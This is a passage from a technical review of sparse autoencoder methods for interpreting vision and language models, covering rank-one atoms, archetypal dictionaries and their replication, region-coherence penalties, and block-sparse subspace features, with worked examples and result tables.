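If the atom is a soft red blob, setting u′ to blue gives a blue blob in the same place with the same outline. A free atom has no separate colour vector to replace. It may have one shape in the red channel and another in the green, so recolouring it means choosing which shape to keep.

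The person can also predict an edit's effect from three short vectors. If v is non-zero on 8 rows and w on 8 columns, the edit can change only 64 of the 1,024 pixels, and it shifts all of them along the same line in colour space. This gives the person more control over the image, and it follows from the algebra alone.

How useful these edits are depends on how the decoder divides up a photograph. If a red car consists of 20 overlapping atoms, recolouring one of them turns only part of the car blue. To turn the whole car blue, a person would have to find all the atoms that contribute to it, some of which may also contribute to the road. The abstract describes the edits as "semantically meaningful", but an edit to a coloured patch is meaningful in a weaker sense than an edit to a car. An experiment could test for this difference by measuring how many latents a person has to change to recolour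 a labelled object, and how much of the background changes with it.

### Sparse latents and stable interventions

Sparsity comes partly from the sparsity penalty. A comparison with the dense SAE means little unless both models had penalties of suitable strength, because the same setting can produce different numbers of active latents in each.

A low penalty is proof of sparse latents only if the atoms have a fixed length, as they do in *PhysSAE*. The Tensor-SAE abstract does not mention whether its atoms have a fixed length.

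The same detail affects the result about intervention strength. If strength means how far the image moves when a latent changes by one unit, it equals the length of the atom, ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ × ‖w‖. Strength would then be constant throughout training if atom lengths were fixed, and would otherwise settle when the atoms stop growing, as they do in most training runs that converge. A stable strength lets someone use the same edit size throughout, but it doesn't show that the edits make sense to people.

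### Efficiency and the loss of accuracy

Matching parameter counts equalises storage but gives the two SAEs very different numbers of latents. Suppose Tensor-SAE has 1,024 latents and an ordinary encoder with 3,072 weights for each latent. A dense SAE with the same number of parameters has only 523 latents. If Tensor-SAE's encoder also consists of rank-one patterns, the dense SAE has only 22. (*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a factorised encoder for language models.) A dense SAE with 22 atoms would have to use each one to represent many unrelated things. Its atoms might then look diffuse because there are so few of them, not because they are unconstrained.

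The reported gain per parameter is plausible because each atom needs so few numbers, but it is hard to reconcile with the loss of pixel accuracy. If Tensor-SAE and the dense SAE have the same number of parameters, Tensor-SAE can't reconstruct better per parameter and also reconstruct less accurately. The parameter counts may have matched only approximately, or "efficiency" may mean something else. The loss may also be relative to larger unconstrained models, or only to the convolutional autoencoder.

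The gain per FLOP needs a different explanation, because rank-one atoms reduce arithmetic much less than storage. An image contains 3,072 numbers, and adding an active atom that covers the whole image updates all of them, whether the atom is free or rank-one. An encoder with ordinary weights doesn't do less arithmetic either. With equal parameters, Tensor-SAE would have more latents to score, so it might do more arithmetic than the dense SAE. It could still easily beat the convolutional autoencoder per FLOP, because the convolutional autoencoder uses each filter weight at many positions and so performs many operations per parameter.

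Tensor-SAE could be useful even if it is less accurate. *SAEBench* (2025), which tests more than 200 SAEs, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their latents in a hierarchy, score worse than other SAEs on traditional measures but do well at detecting concepts and keeping features separate. Justifying a loss of accuracy therefore requires measuring what the model gains in return, and entropy and R² do not measure either of these abilities.

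### Readable pictures and readable networks

Because Tensor-SAE takes pixels as input, its latents describe photographs, not the workings of a vision model. Each atom has a fixed position, so a wheel in the lower left of one picture and the same wheel in the lower right of another need different atoms, even though people would call both a wheel. A latent is better suited to something like "reddish patch near the lower left", which is easy to say but tells a reader little about what the photograph shows.

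The five results in the abstract concern how simple the atoms look and how predictable the edits are. None of them depends on a person's judgement or tests whether people understand the latents better. Atoms can also be readable without a rank-one constraint, since Ayonrinde and colleagues found pen strokes in handwritten digits with free atoms.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Isolating the effect of the atoms' form would require training rank-one and free decoders with the same type of encoder and the same numbers of total and active latents. Under these conditions, the best free dictionary can't do worse than the best rank-one dictionary on the training images, because every rank-one atom is also a permitted free atom. The comparison would therefore show how much the rank-one constraint reduces performance.

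A second comparison would give the rank-one decoder more latents, or let more of them be active, until it reconstructed the images as well as the free decoder. This would show how the rank-one constraint affects someone reading the code. For example, if the rank-one decoder needed 60 active latents where the free decoder needed 20, each atom would have to be much easier to read for the whole code to be easier to read.

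*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) is a useful model for such experiments, although it tests a different constraint and its inputs are language model activations. Each atom can write to only a few neurons, which are chosen at random and fixed before training. In the main comparison, both decoders have an input size of 512, with 4,096 latents, 64 of them active, so they differ in how many weights they learn but not in width or sparsity.

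Unlike a standard SAE, these SAEs also use the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Mendoza-Smith therefore adds a third model with shared weights but free atoms, to separate the effect of restricting the atoms from the effect of sharing the weights. If Tensor-SAE's encoder differs from that of its dense baseline, the experiment needs a similar control.

Mendoza-Smith also separates the quality of the atoms from the encoder's ability to choose them. An encoder picks all the active latents in one pass and may choose the wrong ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower alternative, adds one atom at a time. At each step it chooses the atom that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, then readjusts all the latents chosen so far. When sparse and dense decoders had equal numbers of parameters, part of the remaining gap between them came from the encoder. Applying the same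 search to Tensor-SAE could show whether it loses accuracy because rank-one atoms are too simple or because its encoder selects the wrong ones.

Training runs also vary by chance. The Tensor-SAE abstract gives neither the number of seeds nor a margin of error for its R² of 0.93, so a reader cannot tell how much the score would change in another run. By contrast, Korznikov and colleagues compared their ordinary and partly random SAEs at five levels of sparsity, from 80 to 320 active latents, and repeated the comparison with three seeds at one of these levels. They gave both kinds of SAE the same starting weights, training settings and data order.

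Their random-atom baseline would suit Tensor-SAE well. A researcher could fix a bank of random rank-one atoms and train only the encoder. The colour factors would still be separate from the shapes, and single edits would still be exactly linear. Any advantage of trained rank-one atoms over random ones would therefore have to come from what the trained atoms learned from the photographs.

People could then compare the trained decoders without knowing which was which. After seeing an atom and some photographs that activate its latent, they could do two tasks: mark where a given edit would change a new photograph, and estimate how active the latent is in other photographs. People may well do better at the first task with rank-one atoms, because these make the effect of an edit easy to picture. The second task would test whether rank-one atoms also help people understand what the latent responds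 to.

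## Do atoms built from real activations improve features of large vision models?

Tensor-SAE's constraint needs a grid with axes for colour, height and width, which a vision model's activations lack. The archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues presented in February 2025, instead requires every atom to be an average of activations that the model produces. In the original experiments, this made dictionaries much more similar from one training run to the next. A later small-scale replication traced the gain to how training starts. The researchers did not ask people in either study whether the features were easier to understand.

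### Atoms inside the data

The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman proposed in 1994. In the SAE version, D = WA, each atom is an average of the activations in A, weighted by W. Every atom therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the activations.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the offset is zero and the data are (4, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 4). Giving the first two activations a weight of ½ each produces the atom (4, 1). Infinitely many pairs of free atoms can reproduce all four activations exactly. For example, (5, −1) and (−1, 5) work, even though no activation contains a negative number. If both atoms must lie in the hull, the only exact dictionary is (4, 0) and (0, 4).

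A real dictionary has thousands of atoms in hundreds of dimensions, and many sets of atoms inside the hull might fit the data about equally well. Fel and colleagues prove that archetypal dictionaries from two runs on the same data can differ by at most 2√m × ‖A‖, where m is the number of atoms and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in A. But no atom in the hull can be longer than the longest activation, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy this limit, and the argument for stability therefore depends on the experiments.

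Fel and colleagues' second reason for the constraint is that an unconstrained atom can point in a direction that never occurs in the data, and pushing a network's activations in that direction may not engage any mechanism the network normally uses.

One drawback of averages is that they keep whatever the activations have in common. Suppose the first two numbers of an activation stand for rabbit and cat, and the last two for brown and white. A brown rabbit is (1, 0, 1, 0), a white rabbit is (1, 0, 0, 1), and cats are represented the same way. The average rabbit is (1, 0, ½, ½). No weighted average can produce a pure "rabbit" atom, (1, 0, 0, 0), because the two colour numbers always sum to one. Subtracting the overall mean, (½, ½, ½, ½), before training solves this because the average rabbit becomes (½, −½, 0, 0), which doesn't involve colour.

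DINOv2's activations may have a similar structure. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that each patch's activation is a sum of several mixtures. For example, an activation might be near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures.

### Why the constraint had to be relaxed

DINOv2 produces about 250 million patch activations for the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet. Learning a weight for every pair of atom and activation would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues replaced A with a smaller table, C, of 32,000 cluster centres. They computed these with k-means, which groups similar activations and averages each group. Of the five ways they tried to shrink the data, k-means worked best. Training adjusts W but leaves C fixed.

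Cluster centres miss the extremes of the data because they are averages. In the two-number example, k-means with two clusters gives the centres (4, 1) and (1, 4). Adding non-negative multiples of these centres cannot produce (4, 0), and the closest possible result is (3.76, 0.94).

The relaxed archetypal SAE allows each atom to move a short distance away from the hull of the centres:

D = WC + Λ, where each row of Λ has length at most δ.

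With δ = 1, the atoms can move to (4, 0) and (0, 4), which again reproduce all the data. An atom could also move to (5, 1), which is outside the hull of the real activations, so the relaxed version keeps atoms near the data but not necessarily within the hull.

### Stability and reconstruction

Fel and colleagues experimented on five image models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. For their main comparison of stability and reconstruction, they used four models and five levels of sparsity. They compared SAEs whose atoms are built from real activations with three SAEs with free atoms and two variants of NMF: semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative, and convex NMF, which also builds its atoms from the data.

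To measure stability, they trained each method four times, matched atoms one to one between runs to maximize average cosine similarity, and reported that average. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and 90% of latents inactive. The last column is one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest real activation, so lower values mean the atoms are closer to the data.

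| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE (keeps scores above a threshold) | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as the older methods and reconstructed nearly as well as the best SAEs. Its atoms are close to the data largely because of the constraint.

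An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half of the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, as Fel and colleagues suggest, or that every atom changed somewhat. Stability also depends on the settings, since Nelson and colleagues measured 0.84 for TopK SAEs on the same model. The archetypal experiments measured only the agreement between atoms, not whether the same latents fire for the same input.

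### Can the atoms recover known concepts?

Fel and colleagues devised two benchmarks. The first uses the weights of an image classifier, which give one direction in activation space for each class. For each class, they found the atom with the highest cosine similarity to that direction, then averaged these similarities across classes. They call this average plausibility, though it involves no human judgement and is unrelated to the plausibility score of Colin and colleagues.

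With 32,000 atoms, a TopK SAE scored 0.17 on ConvNeXt, 0.31 on ResNet-50 and 0.29 on ViT. The relaxed archetypal SAE with δ = 1 scored 0.56, 0.62 and 0.50 on the same models. The relaxed SAE did not always score higher with small dictionaries. With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, it scored 0.12 and the TopK SAE scored 0.17.

A classifier's direction for "rabbit" probably points roughly towards the activations for images of rabbits, so atoms made by averaging activations have an advantage on this test. Scoring the cluster centres before training would show how much the SAE adds.

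The second benchmark uses artificial collages of four objects, such as four kinds of gem. Each of the twelve sets of pictures had between 9 and 20 possible objects, and each SAE had as many latents as there were possible objects. For each object, Fel and colleagues found the latent and threshold that best indicated whether it was present.

On DINOv2, average accuracy was 81.4% for the TopK SAE, 94.8% for the strict archetypal SAE and 94.5% for the relaxed one. The other three models gave similar results. The gain is larger than these figures suggest, because even a latent that never fires is often right. When a set has 20 objects, each picture lacks 16 of them, so such a latent is right 80% of the time. With 9 objects, it is right 56% of the time. The TopK SAE was therefore not much better than a latent that never fires, while the archetypal SAEs had clearly learned to separate the objects.

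This is the best evidence that archetypal atoms improve the features themselves. K-means alone scored 76.8%, so grouping the activations does not explain the result by itself. But a dictionary of 9 to 20 atoms is very different from one with thousands, and photographs rarely consist of four separate objects from a fixed list.

### Did the constraint cause the stability?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that the stability comparison started every archetypal run with the same atoms, but started the free SAEs with different random atoms. In the published method, W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom initially equals one cluster centre, and k-means gave the same centres each time. The archetypal runs could therefore agree at the end because their atoms had not moved far.

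They tested this by giving an SAE with free atoms the same starting point. One experiment used DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits, taken from Fel and colleagues' published demonstration. The other used one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The distance in this table is one minus the stability score, so lower is better.

| | DINOv2 distance | Pythia distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia R² |
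|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free atoms, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Free atoms, started at cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |

Free atoms that started at the cluster centres were more stable than archetypal atoms and reconstructed the data better. The shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the constraint reduced it.

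Brzozowski and Chung also tested the opposite case on Pythia, with archetypal runs that shared cluster centres but started from different random weights. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For free atoms with random starts, it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal runs moved towards each other more slowly than the free ones.

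Cosine similarity can also overstate stability. If all activations share a large average component, atoms made from them point in roughly the same direction whatever else they represent. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between different cluster centres was 0.298, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The original stability scores may therefore be somewhat too high. The figures in the second table come from centred data.

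Brzozowski and Chung's replication covers only one class of photographs and one layer of a language model. Its SAEs on DINOv2 explained only about 57% of the variance, compared with 89% in the original study, so the constraint might still help at full scale. The replication still shows that the original comparison could not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start.

Brzozowski and Chung did not rerun the two concept-recovery benchmarks, and they leave open whether archetypal atoms have other advantages. A TopK SAE that starts at the cluster centres would be a useful control for those benchmarks too.

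### What a stable feature is good for

A feature that appears in every run is better to study because other researchers can find it again and results about it do not depend on one random seed. It is also more likely to matter, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the network's predictions, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details.

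This reasoning holds only if the runs start from different atoms. If two runs begin with the same atoms and barely change them, their agreement is not evidence that those atoms fit the data better than others.

Similar atoms may also have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing a feature changes the output in the same way as removing its match from another run. On DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

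A feature that reappears with a second seed may still be hard to interpret. When Colin and colleagues kept only such features, people's ability to locate them hardly changed. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2, built from 128,000 cluster centres, with eight latents active per patch. Some of the latents that matter for classifying an object fire everywhere in the picture *except* on the object. Someone who labelled such a latent from its heatmap might call it "background" and miss its connection with the object.

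Fel and colleagues offer examples rather than human ratings as evidence that archetypal features are readable. In a dictionary of 16,000 atoms for DINOv2, they found latents for the shadows of dogs, for barbers but not their customers, and for the edges of petals. The archetypal SAE also separated a rabbit's ears, face and paws more cleanly than a TopK SAE did. But the researchers picked these appealing examples themselves, and a free dictionary of the same size might contain equally good ones.

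Their other measures can't replace a test with people either. Besides the similarity between atoms, Chiaburu and colleagues tested two more of them: how close atoms are to the data and how many pairs of latents fire together. Neither correlated more strongly than 0.6, in either direction, with either interpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues did not test archetypal SAEs, though, so the measures might be more informative for those.

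### Coherent regions with free atoms

The archetypal constraint does not control where in an image a latent fires. The same atom is available at every patch, so its latent may fire on a bench, some of the grass beside it and a distant wall. Liao, Yang and Wei (July 2026) addressed this in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* with S²AE, which leaves the atoms unconstrained and penalises scattered activity in the codes.

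S²AE first divides each picture into 20 regions. It tends to group patches that are close together and strongly linked by the vision-language model's attention, which controls how much information patches take from each other. Training then adds two penalties to the usual loss.

Both penalties only consider whether a latent is on or off at each patch, so they don't directly discourage strong activations. If latent j is on at n patches in region g, its activity there is s = √n. The exclusive penalty adds up a latent's activity over all the regions and squares the total:

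(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀)².

A latent that is on at four patches in one region has a penalty of 2² = 4. If the four patches are in four different regions, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16. The difference encourages each latent to stay in one region.

The group penalty adds up the activity of all latents in a region. One latent that covers four patches adds √4 = 2, whereas four latents that each cover one patch add 4 in total. This encourages patches in the same region to share latents.

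Liao and colleagues trained S²AE on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. The SAE used the same 114,688 latents for image patches and words, and up to 256 could be active at once. The training data were images captioned by another model.

The coherence score compares the patches where a latent fires with the region they overlap most, dividing the number of patches in both by the number in either. Across 5,000 images, the average score at layer 15 rose from 0.516 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.594 for S²AE. The average gain over all four layers was about 0.06. S²AE still explained more than 99% of the variance, with about 180 to 215 active latents compared with 256 for the ordinary SAE.

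These scores are partly circular, because the regions in the test come from the same clustering method as the regions in the penalties. A fairer test would use object outlines drawn by people. Another experiment switched the penalties on and off and measured how much patches in the same region activate the same latents. Agreement was 0.199 without the penalties, 0.080 with the exclusive penalty alone and 0.153 with both. So although S²AE made latents match regions better, it also made the codes of patches in the same region less alike.

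Liao and colleagues also automatically scored how similar each latent's top images look. For latents that respond to both images and text, the score rose at every layer, for example from 0.492 to 0.518 at layer 15. For latents that respond only to images, it rose at layer 5 but fell at the other three layers, including from 0.479 to 0.441 at layer 15. Image-only latents also grew from 27% to 58% of the latents that could be summarised at layer 15. The average across both groups, weighted by size, rose from 0.507 to 0.538 at layer 5 but fell at the other layers, including from 0.488 to 0.473 at layer 15.

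The gain for latents that respond to both may therefore come partly from less coherent latents moving into the image-only group. The choice of images also favours S²AE, because the procedure tends to select images in which the latent matches a region.

S²AE shows that an SAE can match regions more closely without any constraint on its atoms. This might make its features easier for people to understand, since Colin and colleagues found that the models with the most interpretable features were those whose features fire on small areas, and each region of a picture split into 20 covers about 5% of it on average. But Liao and colleagues used language models to describe the features and did not test whether people understood them. An SAE with archetypal atoms could also use S²AE's penalties on its codes.

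## Should a feature be one direction or a small subspace?

Rank-one and archetypal decoders restrict what an atom can be, but other researchers argue that an ordinary atom is already too narrow. An active latent can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, whereas a curve can point in any direction, and a colour can change hue without becoming stronger or weaker. These researchers therefore treat a block of several atoms as one feature. The atoms in a block switch on together, and their latents can then vary freely. In experiments from 2026, blocks described an image model's activations more compactly than single atoms did, and they kept together some features that ordinary SAEs split. The main experiments did not test whether people understand blocks better.

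### A ring needs two atoms or dozens

Suppose a network represents hue as a circle of radius one, so that the hue at angle θ is the point (cos θ, sin θ). A block with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces every hue exactly. Its two latents are cos θ and sin θ, so they must be allowed to be negative.

An SAE that can activate only one latent for each hue has to place atoms all around the ring and use the nearest one. With 12 evenly spaced atoms, some hues lie 15° from the nearest atom, which leaves an error of sin 15° ≈ 0.26. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. Each latent then fires on one slice of the ring, such as orange or yellow, so the feature splitting here comes from the feature's curved shape.

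Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and at most k latents can be active for it, where k is less than d. The number of atoms N must then satisfy

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where t is the strength of the feature, ε is the largest error allowed, and C does not depend on ε. For the ring, d = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1 and a tenfold gain in accuracy takes about ten times as many atoms. For a feature that fills three dimensions, the exponent with one latent is 2, and the same gain takes about a hundred times as many.

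Once k reaches d, the bound no longer applies, because d atoms can reproduce the feature exactly. Many SAEs have enough active latents for this. With 120, for example, an SAE could use six for each of 20 features. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the number of active latents on artificial activations, each the sum of four features with known subspaces. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used about 32 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it used about 647 and explained only 47% of the variance in the feature's subspace. Four-dimensional features took about eight atoms in both cases. Severe splitting appeared only when the features had many dimensions and few latents were active.

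An L1 penalty can cause splitting even when the budget is large enough. One atom that points straight at an activation has a lower penalty than two atoms that combine to reach it, as with "dog" and "labrador". Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, unless the penalty is very strong, adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, even though the existing atoms can already reproduce everything in the subspace. Their proof does not cover TopK.

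### What ordinary SAEs do with curved features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) looked for curved features in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Activations for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along one of these, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, also changed the model's output smoothly.

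Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations and counted how many latents it took to reproduce each curve. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies. In most of the SAEs, some of the latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, while others fired on years in the same decade. The researchers call this pattern of many partly overlapping latents "dilution".

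Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company that did much of this work, gives an example from the temperature curve. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both are easy to understand, so individual latents can stay readable when a feature is split. However, nothing in the code indicates that cold and heat belong to one scale.

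One remedy is to search for related latents after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which exclude each other. It recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they consider the method unreliable because some latents respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

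### How a block-sparse decoder works

In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Fel and colleagues instead build the grouping into training and call the resulting models block-sparse featurizers. The decoder is the sum over active blocks introduced earlier, x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, where each D_g has b atoms and each z_g has b latents. The encoder scores every latent, and the k blocks with the largest norms stay active. A block's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared scores.

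Suppose three blocks of two have the scores (1.5, 2.0), (2.4, 0.1) and (1.0, 1.0). Their norms are 2.5, 2.4 and 1.4. With k = 1, only the first block stays active, and it keeps both scores. An ordinary TopK rule with two active latents would keep the 2.4 and the 2.0, which come from different blocks. When the block size b is 1, the method reduces to a TopK SAE whose latents can be negative.

The three versions of the method differ mainly in the encoder. The vanilla version has separate weights for the encoder and decoder. The Grassmannian version uses the same weights for both and keeps the atoms within a block at right angles to each other. The group-lasso version replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on the sum of the blocks' norms.

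A block's norm shows how strongly the feature is present, as the value of an ordinary latent does. Its individual latents show which variety of the feature is present, such as which hue, but they are harder to read because the axes are arbitrary. For a hue at 30°, the latents are 0.87 and 0.5. If training had rotated both atoms by 30°, the latents would be 1 and 0, with the same norm, subspace and reconstruction.

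Fel and colleagues make a block much easier to inspect by applying principal component analysis to everything it adds to the reconstruction across many inputs. This finds the directions of greatest variation, and they colour each image patch by its position along the first three. However, the direction of greatest variation need not correspond to anything a person can name.

### Recovering shapes that are known in advance

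To check whether training finds the right blocks, Fel and colleagues generated 128-dimensional data from 128 known features. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four features.

One test matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone could reproduce. The three block-sparse versions had average R² scores between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99 computed from the true subspaces. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting atoms as the feature had dimensions.

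This shows that the method works when its assumption is true, since the data were sums of a few low-dimensional features. Fel and colleagues hypothesize that real activations also have this form, but this result is not evidence for that.

### Shorter descriptions of DINOv3

Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on real activations at a chosen accuracy. Description length measures compactness, not readability. It counts the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the values of their latents, and the part of the activation that the blocks miss, plus a share of the bits needed to send the dictionary.

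Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which atoms are active. Choosing 16 out of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has three atoms, the same dictionary contains 24,576 atoms, and choosing 48 of them individually takes about 497 bits. But the sender has to transmit all three values for a block even if the feature needs only one.

On the last layer of DINOv3, the Grassmannian version had the shortest descriptions when its blocks contained two to four atoms. This was at 80% of variance explained, roughly the lowest level at which image classification and segmentation did not get noticeably worse. Depth estimation needed about 90%.

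The best block size was less clear for the vanilla version. It ranged from one to three, and a block size of one is an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues consider only the direction of the effect reliable, because the differences near the best size were small. They also kept the number of blocks and the number of active blocks the same across block sizes, so a decoder with blocks of three had three times as many atoms as the SAE it was compared with. Description length penalizes the extra atoms, but a stricter test would compare the best SAE of any size with the best block-sparse decoder.

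### How many dimensions does a visual feature have?

A block may not use all its dimensions. Its stable rank estimates how many it uses, and is usually calculated as the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. If the variances along four directions are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 atoms. Fel and colleagues conclude that visual features are on average about three-dimensional, and suggest this may reflect the three-dimensional scenes in the photographs.

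The conclusion depends on the measure. Effective rank gives more weight to the weaker directions, and it is about 3.4 for the four variances above. For blocks of 16 in DINOv3, the effective rank was about 10 in both the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. These blocks therefore had a few strong directions and several weaker ones that carried some variation. Looking only at the first three directions would miss part of what the block adds to the reconstruction.

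The average stable rank also varies between models. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports about 5.3 for blocks of 16 in MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions.

### Object classes, smooth maps and curves

Fel and colleagues also tested how well a single block could detect each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet. Blocks had higher F1 scores than single latents at every level of sparsity, and larger blocks did better. But for each class and block, the researchers used the class labels to find the direction within the block that best detected the class, rather than using the block's norm. A larger block has more directions to search, so part of the gain may come from the search.

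Another test measured how abruptly a block's activity changes between neighbouring patches of an image. With 64 active blocks, the activity maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four latents than for single latents. Smooth maps are easier to look at, and they are consistent with one block following an object while its details change. However, the human tests described earlier linked better localizability to features that fire in a small area, and a smooth map can cover a large area.

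The most detailed example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves at particular angles, and Liv Gorton found in 2024 that SAE latents fill gaps between those angles. Fel and colleagues found one block of 16 atoms that responded to curves at every angle. They rotated an artificial curve through a full turn and split the block's response into harmonics, which are patterns that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

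The first harmonic distinguishes all angles. The second is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, which explains why some of the curve neurons respond to both. A control with random noise in place of the higher harmonics gave only 0.04% for each, so they reflect the network, not the calculation. The result also shows that a block can be hard to read because an angle is a single number, but its three harmonics each take up a plane and together occupy six dimensions.

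Fel and colleagues also searched DINOv3 for blocks that track lighting. They rendered 12 three-dimensional objects under a moving artificial sun and found one block that tracked the amount of light and another that tracked cast shadows, both across all 12 objects. The norm of the first block closely tracked the true brightness. But a norm is a single number, so this does not show that the feature needed several dimensions.

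### Edits inside a block

If a block contains all the varieties of a feature, changing its latents should turn one variety into another. Fel and colleagues tested this on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee, then fixed the corresponding block at different values while the model generated the image. The pretzels had different twists and knots, and the hats changed shape and orientation.

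Fel and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional grid to the values that a block takes in practice, so that they could move through it. Neighbouring points on the grid gave similar images, but they acknowledge that the grid's axes are not interpretable. A person can therefore explore the possible hats but cannot adjust the brim and the crown separately. Fel and colleagues present the images as examples, without scoring them or comparing them with edits to an SAE. They also did not ask people to predict an edit's result or say what a block represents.

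The robot study does compare edits. The robot's instructions named one of two objects on a table, and the researchers looked for a small set of features they could edit to make it reach for the other. They then tested the same features in new scenes. The percentages give the edit's effect as a share of the effect of replacing the full activations.

| What the edit targeted | Blocks edited | Effect | SAE latents edited | Effect |
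|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Appearance in the camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Position of the target | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits in two of the three cases, but each block contained three atoms, and the SAE edits involved fewer atoms in all three cases. The SAE also had a clearly larger effect on the camera image. Blocks are more convenient if a person thinks of each one as a single feature, but these results do not show that they are better for control in general.

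### Subspaces in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models, called SASA, also in June 2026. Like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer, it keeps the groups with the largest norms. It adds a penalty that keeps each group's rank low, so that groups for simple features do not use all their dimensions.

The penalty applies to the matrix D_g E_g, which turns an activation into the group's contribution to the reconstruction. E_g is the group's part of the encoder. The matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, and penalising that sum shrinks weak directions proportionally more than strong ones. On artificial data with groups of 10, the penalty lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for groups matched to eight-dimensional features. The penalty therefore widened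 the gap in effective rank between simple and complex features, though the groups for one-dimensional features still had several dimensions too many.

The main experiment compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on GPT-2. All had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active latents. SASA arranged its atoms in 4,096 groups of six.

| Measure | Three ordinary SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's prediction quality after reconstruction | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
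| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7–37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 46.4–55.2% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | up to 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated explanation score | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption means that other latents take over cases that a feature's main latents should cover. The first test used features such as "starts with S", and the second used ten families such as weekdays, colours and countries. The fourth row shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify the family member, such as Tuesday, from six latents. The classifier was much more accurate with SASA's group than with the best latents of the ordinary SAEs, so the group contained information about which member was present as well as whether the family was.

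SASA's lower absorption came with a reconstruction that lost three to four times as much of GPT-2's prediction quality. Part of its advantage on concept families may also come from the scoring, which counted each group of six atoms as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. First-letter absorption also depended on the settings. With 60 active latents, one ordinary SAE scored 9.1%, lower than SASA's 10.7%. In the family test with 24,576 or more atoms, SASA had the lowest average absorption at every level of sparsity.

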